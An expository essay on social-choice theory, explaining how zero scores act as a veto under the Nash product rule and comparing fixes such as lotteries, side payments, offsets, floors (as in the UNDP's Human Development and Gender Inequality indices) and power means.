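A sub-agent can also exploit the count of positive scores. In a choice between B and C, the third sub-agent could raise its score for C from 0 to 0.001. C would then have three positive scores and win, even though the other two sub-agents would each score it 9 points lower than B.

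Negative scores need a separate check because the rule counts only positive ones. D (10, −3, −3) and an option scoring (9, 0, 0) each have one positive score, so D would win by 10 to 9 despite the harm to the other two sub-agents.

### Choosing between equally large groups

Sometimes several groups tie for largest. Suppose the only thing to share is a ring, which is worth 3 to Alice and 5 to Bob. Only one of them can have a positive utility. Caragiannis and colleagues' algorithm takes any one of the largest groups, so it could choose either Alice or Bob.

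Amanatidis and colleagues word the second stage differently. They compare all the allocations that give as many people as possible something of value, then choose the one with the largest product. Bob gets the ring because his utility for it is 5 and Alice's is 3. But if Alice measured her utility in units a tenth of the size, her utility for the ring would be 30 and she would get it instead.

Changing the unit of one person's utility normally doesn't affect the product rule's ranking, but here it can, because Alice's unit affects only the allocations in which she gets something. Deriving the rule by replacing everyone's zeros with the same ε and letting ε shrink to zero doesn't avoid this difficulty, because an ε on Alice's scale may be worth more or less than an ε on Bob's.

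Spliddit reduces the problem by giving everyone 1,000 points. But if the ring is the only item, Alice and Bob both put 1,000 points on it, and somebody still has to choose between them. Both versions of the rule keep the guarantees about envy and Pareto improvements, because the proofs work for any largest group.

### When some people dislike an item

The guarantees depend on nobody disliking any item. *Greedy Algorithms for Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2019) shows what can go wrong with two people and three items, which we can think of as a piano, a dog and a lamp. The piano is worth 2 to Alice and −4 to Bob, the dog is worth −4 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and the lamp is worth 1 to each.

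Alice and Bob can both be above zero, so the largest group contains both of them. The table shows the four allocations in which one gets the piano and the other gets the dog.

| Alice gets | Bob gets | Utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and lamp | Dog | 3, 2 | 6 |
| Piano | Dog and lamp | 2, 3 | 6 |
| Dog and lamp | Piano | −3, −4 | 12 |
| Dog | Piano and lamp | −4, −3 | 12 |

The other four allocations have products of 0 or −2, so the largest product is 12. The rule gives Alice the dog and Bob the piano, although both would be better off if they swapped. The envy guarantee fails too. If Alice has the dog and the lamp, she envies Bob for the piano, and removing any one of the three items would not end her envy.

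The mistake in this example is easy to correct. The first stage finds that both people can be above zero, but the second stage doesn't require them to be. If we add that requirement, only the allocations with a product of 6 remain, and they are good ones.

This correction isn't always enough. Suppose three people with identical tastes share two gifts worth 1 each and two chores worth −1 each. At most two people can be above zero, and only if each of them gets a gift and the third person does both chores, which gives utilities of 1, 1 and −2. The third person would still envy the others after losing one chore. Giving two people a gift and a chore each and the third person nothing would be fairer, since everyone would be at zero. But the rule rejects this division because nobody has a positive utility.

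Aleksandrov and Walsh found fast methods that prevent both problems in special cases, such as when everyone has identical tastes. Other researchers avoid the problems by limiting the cases they study. *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024), for example, studies the product only when nobody's utility is negative.

### Drawing lots

A group can look for a new option that leaves no one at zero, instead of ranking the options that do. The coin toss for Alice and Bob's hat did this, raising the product from 0 to 0.25. In the example from Amanatidis and colleagues, where two of three people want the same good, tossing a coin for that good gives expected scores of (0.5, 0.5, 2) and a product of 0.5.

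A lottery can only help a sub-agent that scores above zero in at least one of the options. Alice and Bob each do well in one of the hat's two possible results. But the third sub-agent scores zero in both B and C, so its expected score is zero in any lottery between them.

A lottery can give every sub-agent a positive expected score even when each option harms most of the group. Suppose the options are (10, −3, −3), (−3, 10, −3) and (−3, −3, 10). Choosing one at random gives each sub-agent an expected score of 4/3, so all of them have a reason to agree in advance. Two of them will want to withdraw after the draw, so this works only if the agreement is binding.

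The coin toss for the hat must be binding. If Alice wins, giving her the hat has a product of zero, while tossing again has a product of 0.25. A group that reapplied the rule after each toss would therefore always toss again.

Caragiannis and colleagues call lotteries "hardly appropriate" for the problems on Spliddit, where people use the outcome only once. A fair toss does not console a brother who ends up with nothing, but the two-stage rule can also leave him with nothing. If several groups are equally large, a lottery at least gives him a chance of being in the one that benefits.

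A group with several decisions to make can divide the wins among its members without a lottery. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about where to eat and which film to see, and each decision is worth 1 to the person who gets their way. Each decision on its own leaves one of them at zero, but if Alice chooses the restaurant and Bob chooses the film, they both score 1. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, extend the theory of fair division to choices of this kind. One of their standards, "proportionality up to one issue", requires that each of n people would get at least 1/n of their best possible total if they could change the result of a single decision.

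### Averaging before or after multiplying

The coin toss for the hat improves the product only if we average before multiplying. If we multiply first, each of the two possible results has a product of zero, so the average product is zero too.

To see what difference the order makes, suppose Alice and Bob can choose a guaranteed score of 4 each or one of two coin tosses.

| Option | Product of expected scores | Expected product | Expected geometric mean |
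|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) | 25 | 50 | 5 |

Averaging first protects each person's prospects. It ranks the two coin tosses equally because Alice and Bob each have an even chance of getting 10 in both. Multiplying first protects what each person ends up with, so a toss that always leaves one of them with nothing scores zero. If the scores are days of holiday, Alice and Bob might reasonably toss a coin for all 10. If they are days' worth of food in a famine, (4, 4) is clearly better.

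The order also determines whether the group's choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice. Averaging first violates them, as the toss for the hat showed. If we multiply first, each result has a single product, and the group satisfies the axioms by maximising the product's expected value. But the group then never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

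When we multiply the scores within each result and then average over results, taking a root of each product can also change how the options rank, although it can't when the scores are certain. Without the root, the average favours large gambles that everyone wins or loses together. A coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) has an expected product of 50, while (5, 5) for certain has a product of 25. The expected geometric mean, which uses the square root of each product, is 5 for both.

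### One trial or many

Machine learning researchers have used both orders in work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards in advance. In a medical trial, for example, each arm is a treatment and each round is a new patient. To discourage the learner from sacrificing some patients for others, researchers can judge it by the geometric mean of the rewards across all rounds. The Nash regret is the best arm's average reward minus this geometric mean.

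In *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026) average each round's reward over the learner's random choices before taking the geometric mean across rounds. The learner has to try unfamiliar arms, but a round with an expected reward close to zero would pull the geometric mean towards zero. In each early round, their method therefore has a one-half chance of drawing the arm from a random mixture whose expected reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best arm's, where d is the number of features that describe an arm. If the arms are treatments described by four features, each early patient can expect at least a tenth of the best treatment's benefit.

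In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) argues for multiplying first, which means taking the geometric mean over one complete run of the trial and then averaging over possible runs. Suppose there are 100 patients and two treatments, with average benefits of 1 and 0. A coin decides which treatment the first patient gets, and everyone else gets the better one. If we average first, the first patient counts as 0.5 and the geometric mean is about 0.993. If we multiply first, half of the possible trials score 1 and the other half score 0, so the average is 0.5.

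Ghosh points out that patients go through one irreversible sequence of treatments, so an average over imaginary reruns of the trial doesn't describe what happened to them. He therefore also gives a guarantee that holds for a single run with high probability.

But multiplying first brings back the zero veto. Ghosh proves that if a learner has a positive chance of trying an arm with an average reward of zero, later success cannot make up for it. He therefore assumes that every arm has a positive average reward, though the learner doesn't need to know how small it is. His method's regret then shrinks at roughly the same rate as the best methods achieve when averaging comes first. In a medical trial, though, some treatments may be useless, which would violate the assumption. A trial that gave one patient in a million such a treatment would then score the same as one that helped nobody.

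Ghosh's measure does not fully describe what happened to the patients either, because it multiplies the average benefits of the treatments they received. If a treatment cures 90% of patients and does nothing for the rest, everyone who receives it counts as 0.9, including those it fails to cure. If we multiplied the patients' actual results instead, one uncured patient would make the product zero. Ghosh's objection to averaging over imaginary reruns applies here too, since an average cure rate does not help someone who stays ill.

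Averaging first can't always prevent a zero either. If the trial's plan always gives the first patient the useless treatment, her expected benefit is zero, and so is the product. To avoid this, the plan has to give her some chance of a better treatment.

### Side payments

A payment can raise everyone above zero in the actual result, so we don't have to choose between averaging before multiplying and averaging after. Suppose the hat is worth 20 dollars to both Alice and Bob. If Alice takes it and pays Bob 10 dollars, each gains 10 dollars and the product is 100 in either order. A coin toss for the hat gives the same expected gains but leaves the loser with nothing.

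Transferring points between sub-agents can also change which option wins. If the three sub-agents in our example can do this without loss, each option's product is largest when they share its points equally.

| Option | Total points | Each sub-agent's share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 6.67 | 296 |
| A | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| D | 4 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

B now beats A, and the whole ranking matches the sum rule's. The product rule affects only how the sub-agents divide the points. The third sub-agent's zero no longer blocks B, because the other two have enough points to give it more than the 4 it would get from A.

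Compensation requires something that everyone values and can pass on, such as money. It also has to be worth as much to the recipient as to the giver, or the total will change. Someone torn between working and resting might make up for lost rest with a free Sunday, but it is hard to say how many hours would be enough. A hiring panel can't use payments, because paying a member to accept a candidate would be a bribe.

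## Does adding a constant or setting a minimum score solve the problem?

A group that can't arrange lotteries or payments can change the scores before multiplying them. It can add a constant to every score (an offset) or raise any score below a chosen minimum to that minimum (a floor). Both can keep zeros out of the product, but somebody has to choose the constant or the minimum, and that choice can determine which option wins.

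### Adding a constant to every score

With an offset of c, the product rule multiplies c + u₁, c + u₂ and so on. Option A (4, 4, 4) then has a total of (4 + c)³, and option B (10, 10, 0) has c(10 + c)².

| Option | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 4, 4) | 64 | 125 | 216 | 1,124,864 |
| B (10, 10, 0) | 0 | 121 | 288 | 1,210,000 |
| C (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 18 | 1,020,100 |
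| D (10, −3, −3) | 90 | 44 | 12 | 1,034,990 |

Any positive offset c breaks the tie between B and C in favour of B, as it should, but the ranking of A and B depends on the size of c. A and B have equal totals when 2c² + 13c − 16 = 0, at a c of about 1.06. A ranks higher below that value, and B ranks higher above it.

If the added constant c is below about 0.26, D still ranks above A, because −3 + c is negative and the two minus signs cancel. D's factors are all positive only when c is greater than 3.

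Multiplying out the brackets for three sub-agents shows what the offset does. The total is

c³ + c² × (sum of the scores) + c × (sum of the products of each pair) + (product of the scores).

The first term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If c is zero, only the product of the scores is left. If c is very large, the term with the sum outweighs the two after it, so the group is in effect using the sum rule. At c = 100, the ranking is already B, A, D, C, the same as the ranking by sums. As c shrinks towards zero, the ranking of options without negative scores approaches that of the two-stage rule.

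The offset therefore determines how strong the veto is. Suppose the third sub-agent scores an option zero and the other two both score it x. The table shows how high x must be for the option to beat A.

| Offset | Score needed from each of the other two |
|---|---|
| 0 | No score is high enough |
| 0.01 | 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| Very large | 6 |

If scores can't exceed 10, a zero still blocks every such option at c = 1, as long as A is available.

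A larger offset also weakens the preference for compromise. When Alice and Bob divided 100 dollars with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the product rule gave Alice 70 dollars. With an offset of c dollars, she gets 70 + 0.4c dollars until c reaches 75, and all 100 dollars from then on.

Adding a tiny constant, such as a thousandth, doesn't avoid the choice, because the result can still depend on the constant's size. Statisticians who take logarithms of proportions have often added one when some of the proportions are zero. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) warns that the conclusions are often very sensitive to the constant, because small numbers have large negative logarithms. Here, offsets of one thousandth and one millionth both look negligible next to scores of 10, but they change whether B beats an option that everyone scores at 0.1. B's product is about 0.1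 with the first offset and 0.0001 with the second, while the other option's stays at about 0.001.

### The units matter again

An offset also removes the product rule's main advantage, its independence from the unit of anyone's scores. At c = 1, A beats B by 125 to 121. If the third sub-agent divides all its scores by 10, its preferences don't change, but A's product falls to 5 × 5 × 1.4 = 35 while B's stays at 121, so B wins. Without the offset, A wins in either unit, by 64 to 0 or 6.4 to 0.

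Adding a constant c to every score lets a sub-agent gain by exaggerating. At c = 2, B wins by 288 to 216. If the third sub-agent doubles all its scores, its zero for B stays zero, but its 4 for A becomes 8. A's product rises to 6 × 6 × 10 = 360 while B's stays at 288, so the third sub-agent gets the option it prefers.

If everyone changes units together, the effect is the same as changing the offset. For any positive number a,

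1 + au = a × (1/a + u).

Adding 1 to scores out of 100 gives the same ranking as adding 0.1 to the same scores expressed out of 10, because the products differ only by a factor that is the same for every option. A group that always adds 1 because it seems the natural choice therefore makes the strength of the veto depend on its scale.

Moulin showed that only the sum is unaffected by where each person's zero is, and only the product is unaffected by the units. Adding a constant to each score before multiplying gives a rule between the two that depends on both the zeros and the units, so a group that uses one has to agree on a zero and a unit for each sub-agent.

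### Logarithms of data with zeros

Economists who measure the effects of policies have analyzed this problem most thoroughly. They often average the change in the logarithm of people's income, because this approximates a percentage change. Since zero has no logarithm, many use ln(1 + income) or a similar function instead. Chen and Roth (2022) show in *Logs with zeros?* that the results can then depend entirely on the unit used to measure income.

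Suppose a training programme takes one person in ten from no income to 1,000 dollars and doesn't affect anyone else. The average change in ln(1 + income) is 0.69 if we count in dollars, 1.15 if we count in cents and 0.07 if we count in thousands of dollars. Someone who read these as percentages would report very different effects from the same data.

Chen and Roth proved that this happens with every continuous, increasing function that is defined at zero and behaves like the logarithm for large values. If a policy changes the proportion of people at zero, a researcher can get an average effect of any size by choosing the unit of measurement. Adding a different constant does not help, because that is the same as changing the unit.

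To see how much this matters in practice, they took ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used a function of this kind and multiplied the outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. In five of them, the estimated effect changed by more than 100%. In one of these five, a study by Carranza and colleagues of a policy that led more people to work, the estimate rose from 0.201 to 0.453. In theory, the estimate should change by about ln 100, or 4.6, times the policy's effect on the proportion of people above zero. That effect was 0.055, so the predicted change is 0.253, and the actual change was 0.252. The estimate changed by less than 10% in only three papers, and in those the policy had almost no effect on who was at zero.

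We can treat a switch from B to A as a policy of this kind. It raises one sub-agent from 0 to 4 and lowers the other two from 10 to 4. The average change in ln(c + score) is 1.39 at c = 0.01, 0.01 at c = 1 and −0.10 at c = 2. No offset is correct, because a rise from 0 to 4 can't be expressed as a ratio, so the data don't determine how to weigh it against a fall from 10 to 4.

The theorem shows that changing the constant can produce an effect of any size, but a choice rule uses only the effect's sign, so this doesn't mean that any option can be made to win. When all the factors are positive, adding a constant never ranks an option below one that is worse for some sub-agent and better for none, so C can't beat B whatever the constant is. The danger is limited to choices in which some sub-agents gain and others lose.

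A second theorem in the same paper shows that when outcomes can be zero, no measure of a policy's effect can be an average of the effects on individuals, independent of the unit, and calculable from the data all at once. The third condition is hard to meet because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the policy. A group choosing between options doesn't have this difficulty, since it knows every sub-agent's score for each option. It could count how many sub-agents prefer one option to the other, which is an average over individuals and needs no unit. Majority voting would choose B over A by two to one. Its well-known flaw is that with three or more options, a majority can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

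Chen and Roth suggest that researchers who care more about gains to the poor should say directly how much a move away from zero is worth. A group could choose its offset in the same way, by making an explicit value judgement about how far one sub-agent should be willing to fall from a score of 10 to raise another from 0 to 1. With an offset of c, the two changes balance if the first sub-agent falls to 9c/(1 + c), which is 4.5 at c = 1 and about 0.8 at c = 0.1. A group that would accept a fall to 7 but no further would need an offset of 3.5.

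### Smooth Nash welfare

Offsets have also produced guarantees of fairness. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, study things that many people can enjoy at once, such as a library. They choose the outcome that maximises

ln(c + u₁) + ln(c + u₂) + … + ln(c + uₙ),

which is the product rule with an offset. They call it smooth Nash welfare.

In 2016, voters in Durham, North Carolina, considered four projects: a new school, a bigger library, a renovated college and a better museum. In an invented example based on these projects, the city can afford two. Just over half of the voters want the school and the library, just under half want the college and the museum, and a few want other pairs. Counting votes would fund the school and the library and ignore nearly half the city. One project from each pair would be a reasonable compromise. But because a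 few people want other pairs, every choice leaves somebody at zero, which makes the plain product zero for all of them.

Adding 1 to each voter's utility can solve the problem. Suppose 51 voters want the first pair of projects, the school and the library, and 49 want the second pair, with each project worth 1 to the people who want it. A compromise that funds one project from each pair gives a product of 2¹⁰⁰, which is far larger than the 3⁵¹ from funding the school and the library. The compromise wins until the larger side has at least 64 of the 100 voters.

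The plain product can also go wrong when it isn't zero. In an example from Fain and colleagues, a town has to settle several yes-or-no questions, say ten. Ten specialists each care about only one question, no two about the same one, and get a utility of 1 if the answer to it is yes. Ten generalists get 1 for every no and 0.1 for every yes. Answering yes to everything gives all 20 people a utility of 1. Any other set of answers leaves at least one specialist at zero, so maximizing the plain product means answering yes to everything. The generalists make up half the town and agree on every question, but they get 1 each when they could have had 10.

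With an offset of 1, answering no to everything gives the largest product, 11¹⁰ or about 26 billion, while answering yes to everything gives 2²⁰, or about a million. Fain and colleagues consider this result fairer because the specialists can't agree on what they want. That is debatable, since each specialist wanted only one thing and none of them gets it.

They wanted to guarantee that every group does well in proportion to its size. Half the town, for instance, should get at least half of what it could have if it made all the decisions. This is often impossible to achieve exactly, so they allowed some slack. A group containing a fraction f of the people has a valid complaint if, under some other outcome, f times each member's utility would be at least that member's present utility plus the slack, and more than that for at least one member. They measured utility so that the most anyone can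 get from a single decision is 1.

They proved that with an offset of 1 and a slack of 2, nobody has a valid complaint in problems such as choosing one answer to each question or choosing a committee of a fixed size. They also proved that no slack below 1 is enough for every problem of this kind.

The proof depends on the offset. If a decision is worth v to someone whose utility is u, reversing it lowers ln(1 + u) by at most v/u, because v is never more than 1. Over all the decisions, these losses add up to at most 1 per person, or n for everyone. If a group had a valid complaint, replacing the decisions one at a time with those the group wants would bring gains that add up to more than n. At least one replacement would then raise the total, which is impossible if the total is already at its maximum. Without the offset, reversing the only decision that benefits someone would cause an infinite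 loss, and the argument would fail.

In the town with ten questions, the guarantee rules out answering yes to everything, because each generalist would get only 1, which is 4 short of their fair share of 5. But it allows the town to say yes to five questions. Each generalist then gets 5.5, half of the specialists get what they want, and nobody has a valid complaint. Every specialist ends up with nothing because of the offset rule, not the guarantee.

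A guarantee with a slack of 2 is weak when there are few decisions. In Durham, nobody can get more than 2 in total, so even a group that gets nothing has no valid complaint under it. The guarantee also covers only certain kinds of problem. Fain and colleagues show that no fixed offset guarantees a good result when projects have different costs and must fit a budget, and they use a different method there.

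Their way of measuring utility solves the problem of units. Everyone's best single decision counts as 1, so adding 1 to each person's utility adds the value of that person's own best decision. If Bob multiplies all his numbers by ten, the constant added to his utility also grows tenfold, and the ranking stays the same.

The sub-agents in our example could similarly each use a tenth of their own highest score as the offset. The offsets are then 1, 1 and 0.4, and A beats B by 110 to 48. Changing units doesn't affect this result, but adding an option can. If someone adds an option with scores of (0, 0, 40), the third sub-agent's offset rises to 4, and B beats A by 484 to 200. The new option changes the winner even though its own product is only 44. This violates the independence condition that Nash used to derive the product.

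### The minimums in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has to deal with zeros every year, because it multiplies figures for nearly every country. Its Human Development Index is the geometric mean of three indices, for health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the formula for each:

(actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

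| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Reason for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years | No country had a lower figure in the 20th century |
| Schooling | 0 years | 18 years expected, 15 years on average | Societies can survive without formal education |
| Income per person | 100 dollars | 75,000 dollars | Official figures miss much of what people in the poorest economies produce for themselves |

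For income, the formula uses logarithms of all three values. For education, it uses the ordinary average of two indices, one for the schooling children can expect and one for the schooling adults have had.

Each index is zero at its minimum, which the notes call a "natural zero". A country with a life expectancy of 20 would have a health index of zero, and its overall score would be zero however rich it was. The UNDP avoids the veto by setting the health and income minimums below any level it expects to see. The education index is an ordinary average of two indices, so it would cancel the overall score only if both were zero.

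Where the zero is set still affects the scores, especially those of poor countries. Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023 and an overall score of 0.515. If the minimum were 40 years instead of 20, Benin's overall score would fall to about 0.465, while the score of a country with a life expectancy of 85 would not change.

### Ravallion's criticism

A minimum that no country reaches prevents zeros, but it doesn't prevent scores close to zero, which lower the product almost as drastically. Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the new index soon after the UNDP switched to multiplication. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score unchanged if it lost a year of life expectancy. The amount was about 9,000 dollars per person per year in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe,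 the poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's score.

The formula in the 2025 notes shows how this happens. If a country has an income of Y dollars per person and a life expectancy of L years, losing a small part of a year is balanced by extra income at a rate, per year of life, of

Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20) dollars.

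With a minimum income of 100 dollars and a life expectancy of 50, the index implies that an extra year of life is worth 77 dollars at an income of 1,000 dollars, but only 35 cents at an income of 110. When income Y is close to the minimum, the logarithm of Y/100 is close to zero, so a small rise in income increases the income index by a large proportion. Going from 110 to 120 dollars nearly doubles it. If the minimum were 10 dollars, the extra year would be worth almost 9 dollars at an income of 110, about 25 times as much.

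Ravallion found that the change to multiplication was mainly responsible, although different minimums would have reduced its effect. The change lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. In the index, a year of life was worth more than 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the index for the UNDP in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), a post on a New York University research institute's website. He argued that the index measures capabilities, or what people are able to do and be, and that nobody should treat its trade-offs as statements about what things are worth. On his reading, the large sums for rich countries show only that extra income adds little to capabilities there. He also pointed out that the new formula barely changed Africa's relative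 position. Africa's score was 62.3% of the world's, compared with 64.1% under the old formula.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez was inconsistent to call the trade-offs irrelevant while also criticising the old index for its constant trade-offs. The reply seems fair. Even if the index measures only capabilities, it's hard to believe that an extra 52 cents a year adds more to what a person can do than losing a year of life takes away.

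Ravallion proposed an alternative index, based on work by Satya Chakravarty. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that it has more sensible trade-offs but found that the official index ranks countries more sensibly. He traced both faults to particular axioms and showed how to construct an index without them. The criticism is therefore most serious when a government uses the index to choose between policies, and less serious when someone only wants to compare countries, because few countries are near the minimum.

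### A parliament with no women

Two other UNDP indices contain real zeros, and the technical notes describe a different treatment for each. The first index adjusts the Human Development Index for inequality within each country. It measures inequality in schooling by dividing the geometric mean of people's years of schooling by the ordinary mean and subtracting the result from 1. A single person who never went to school would make the geometric mean zero and the inequality measure 1, its maximum, so the UNDP adds one year to everyone's schooling.

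The result depends on the size of the constant. If half the adults in a country have no schooling and half have nine years, adding one year to everyone's total gives an inequality of 0.43, while adding one month gives 0.81. With the month, the education index would be 19% of its original value, instead of 57% with the year.

The Gender Inequality Index uses a floor. It runs from 0, when women and men fare equally, to 1, when one sex fares as badly as possible on everything. The UNDP first combines the figures for women into

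(10/M × 1/B)^(1/6) × (P × E)^(1/6) × L^(1/3).

The UNDP's Gender Inequality Index calculates a figure for women by multiplying terms based on five measures: the number of mothers who die per 100,000 births, the number of births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19, women's share of seats in parliament, the share of women with some secondary education, and the share of women in the labour force. It then does something similar for men and compares the two results. If a parliament had no women, the women's figure would be zero and the index would be 1, even if women did as well as men in everything else. The UNDP therefore enters a minimum of 0.1% for women's share of seats.

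The 0.1% floor doesn't follow from the idea of gender equality, but it affects the women's figure for a parliament with no women. Since P has an exponent of 1/6, raising the floor tenfold to 1% would multiply that figure by 10^(1/6), or about 1.47, which is a 47% increase. Lowering the floor to 0.01% would reduce the figure by 32%.

The effect on the whole index is smaller. In UNDP's *Gender Inequality Index* (2025), whose figures are mostly for 2023, Yemen has the lowest share of women in parliament, at 0.3%, and the highest inequality, at 0.838. The table below shows what Yemen's index would be with no women in parliament and its other figures unchanged.

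| Floor | Yemen's index with no women in parliament |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.905 |
| 0.1% | 0.863 |
| 1% | 0.805 |

Yemen would come last with any of these floors, because the next highest index is Nigeria's, at 0.677. The choice of floor matters more for countries that are close together in the ranking, but it has little effect at the moment because no country in the table has a share of exactly zero.

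A minimum score makes all values below it count the same. This rarely matters for women's share of seats in parliament, where the minimum is 0.1%, because a single woman would make up less than 0.1% only in a parliament with more than 1,000 members. The first woman to win a seat will therefore nearly always improve the index. For maternal mortality, however, the UNDP counts any rate above 1,000 deaths per 100,000 births as 1,000, which sets a minimum for the health part of the women's figure. It reasons that countries above this level don't differ in their inability to support maternal health. But if Chad cut its rate from the 1,063 in the table to 1,000, about 60 fewer mothers would die for every 100,000 births, and its index would not improve.

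### Scores with no lower bound

The UNDP can use these methods because its figures have natural lower limits. Years of schooling and the number of women in parliament, for example, cannot fall below zero. Utilities usually have no such limit, since any outcome could be worse.

If scores have no lower limit, no fixed offset can keep every factor positive. With an offset of 100, a score of −101 produces a negative factor, and two negative factors multiply to a positive number. The group could instead choose the offset after seeing the scores, making it just large enough to raise the lowest score to 1. If the options are A, B and C, the lowest score is 0, so the offset is 1 and A beats B by 125 to 121. Adding D lowers the minimum to −3 and raises the offset to 4. B then beats A by 784 to 512, and D comes last with 14. Someone who prefers B can therefore make it win by proposing a terrible option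 that nobody will choose. If that option is terrible enough, the offset becomes so large that the group is in effect using the sum rule.

A floor works for any score, however low. With a floor of 0.1, the totals are 64 for A, 10 for B and 0.1 for both C and D, so A wins and D no longer benefits from having two negative scores. The result also depends on the units. If the third sub-agent divides its scores by 10, A's total falls to 6.4 and B wins.

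The more serious problem is that a minimum score treats every score below it as equally bad. With a minimum of 0.1, (10, 10, −3000) has the same total as B, and (11, 11, −3000) has a higher one. If A is unavailable, the group will accept a disaster for the third sub-agent to gain one point for each of the others. It could prevent this by rejecting any option that gives a sub-agent a score below some limit, but that would bring back the veto, and the group would have to decide who sets the limit.

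## Which other formulas weaken the veto?

Instead of changing the scores with offsets or floors, a group can replace the product with a formula in which one zero doesn't cancel the other scores. Welfare economists often use power means, while decision analysts have a formula that multiplies but keeps zeros out of the product.

### Power means

A power mean raises every score to some power p, averages the results, and then undoes the power:

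((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

If p is 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, so the product rule is the case p = 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest score, and as p rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the whole family to design voting rules, but includes the highest-score version mainly for completeness because it is so unfair.

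A single zero makes the power mean zero exactly when p is zero or negative. If p is positive, 0^p is 0, so the zero adds nothing to the sum but doesn't cancel the other scores. At p = 0, the power mean is the geometric mean, which is zero because the product of the scores is zero. If p is negative, u^p grows without limit as u approaches zero, and so does the average. That average is then raised to the power 1/p, which is also negative, so the result shrinks to zero.

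For any positive p, option A (4, 4, 4) has a power mean of 4 and option B (10, 10, 0) has a power mean of 10 × (2/3)^(1/p), so B wins if p is above about 0.44. Option C (1, 1, 0) always has a tenth of B's power mean, so B and C no longer tie. The table also shows how high x must be for an option scored (x, x, 0) to beat A.

| p | B's power mean | Score needed from each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
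| 1 | 6.67 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4.44 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 1.98 | 20.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 231 |
| 0 or below | 0 | No score is high enough |

When p is negative, even a positive score can block an option. At p = −1, the power mean of three scores is always less than three times the lowest score. If the third sub-agent gives an option a 1, the option's mean stays below 3, so it cannot beat A even if the other two sub-agents each give it a million. Under the product rule, scores above 8 from the other two would be enough.

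### What the exponent means

In a power mean, a small gain for a sub-agent with a score of u counts in proportion to u^(p−1). A small gain for a sub-agent at 2.5 therefore counts the same as an equal gain for one at 10 when p = 1, twice as much when p = 0.5, four times as much when p = 0 and sixteen times as much when p = −1. A group can choose p by deciding which of these ratios seems right.

The exponent also changes the effect of the weights. When Alice and Bob divided 100 dollars with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the product rule gave Alice 70 dollars. A weighted power mean gives her about 84 dollars at p = 0.5 and 60 dollars at p = −1, and her share approaches 50 dollars as p falls further. We can find these numbers without the last step of the formula, which undoes the power. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) points out that this step never changes which option is best, but without it we have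 to look for the smallest weighted sum of powers instead of the largest when p is negative.

Bob gets some money at every p below 1, because u^(p−1) grows without limit as his share approaches zero. With an offset, Alice could get everything. A power mean with p between 0 and 1 therefore removes the veto but still gives a lot of weight to gains for someone near zero.

It gives less protection when people share things they can't split. Suppose ten people share ten paintings. One person is a collector who values each painting at 10, and the others value each at 1. The sum rule gives the collector all ten, and the product rule gives each person one. At p = 0.5, the collector gets three and two people get nothing.

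Lim and colleagues found that p = 0 is also a boundary for computing fair allocations. They studied allocations in which nobody would envy anyone else after removing any one good from the other person's bundle, and they assumed at most three more goods than people. A fast algorithm finds the best such allocation if p is zero or negative, but the problem is NP-hard if p is above 0 and at most 1.

How much a fairness requirement can lower the power mean also depends on p. For positive p, it can reduce the mean by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people, but for p at or below zero the factor has a fixed limit. The example of the ten paintings shows why. If anyone gets two paintings, somebody gets none, so the fair allocation is one each, which reduces the sum from 100 to 19. The product rule would have chosen one each anyway. The veto is useful here because it ensures that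 everyone gets something.

Some organisations may want a different p for different decisions. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, give the example of a food bank that has to move perishable donations quickly without neglecting any neighbourhood, and has to allocate each donation before knowing what will arrive next. They proved that if donations follow a stable random pattern, a simple method works for whichever p below 1 the food bank chooses. The method gives each item to the recipient who would raise the power mean most. After T items, its average shortfall compared with perfect hindsight is roughly proportional to 1/T. If the pattern changes during the day, records from one similar day are enough to do about as well.

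Power means can also be combined with an offset. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider how to train a language model on many people's preferences when an AI system guesses most of them. They could replace only 20% of the guesses with correct answers, and had to decide whose to replace. They measured how well the training data represented each person on a scale from 0 to 1, added 0.5, and compared p = 1 with p = −5. When p is −5, a gain for someone at 0 counts 729 times as much as a gain for someone at 1, whereas without the offset it would count infinitely more.

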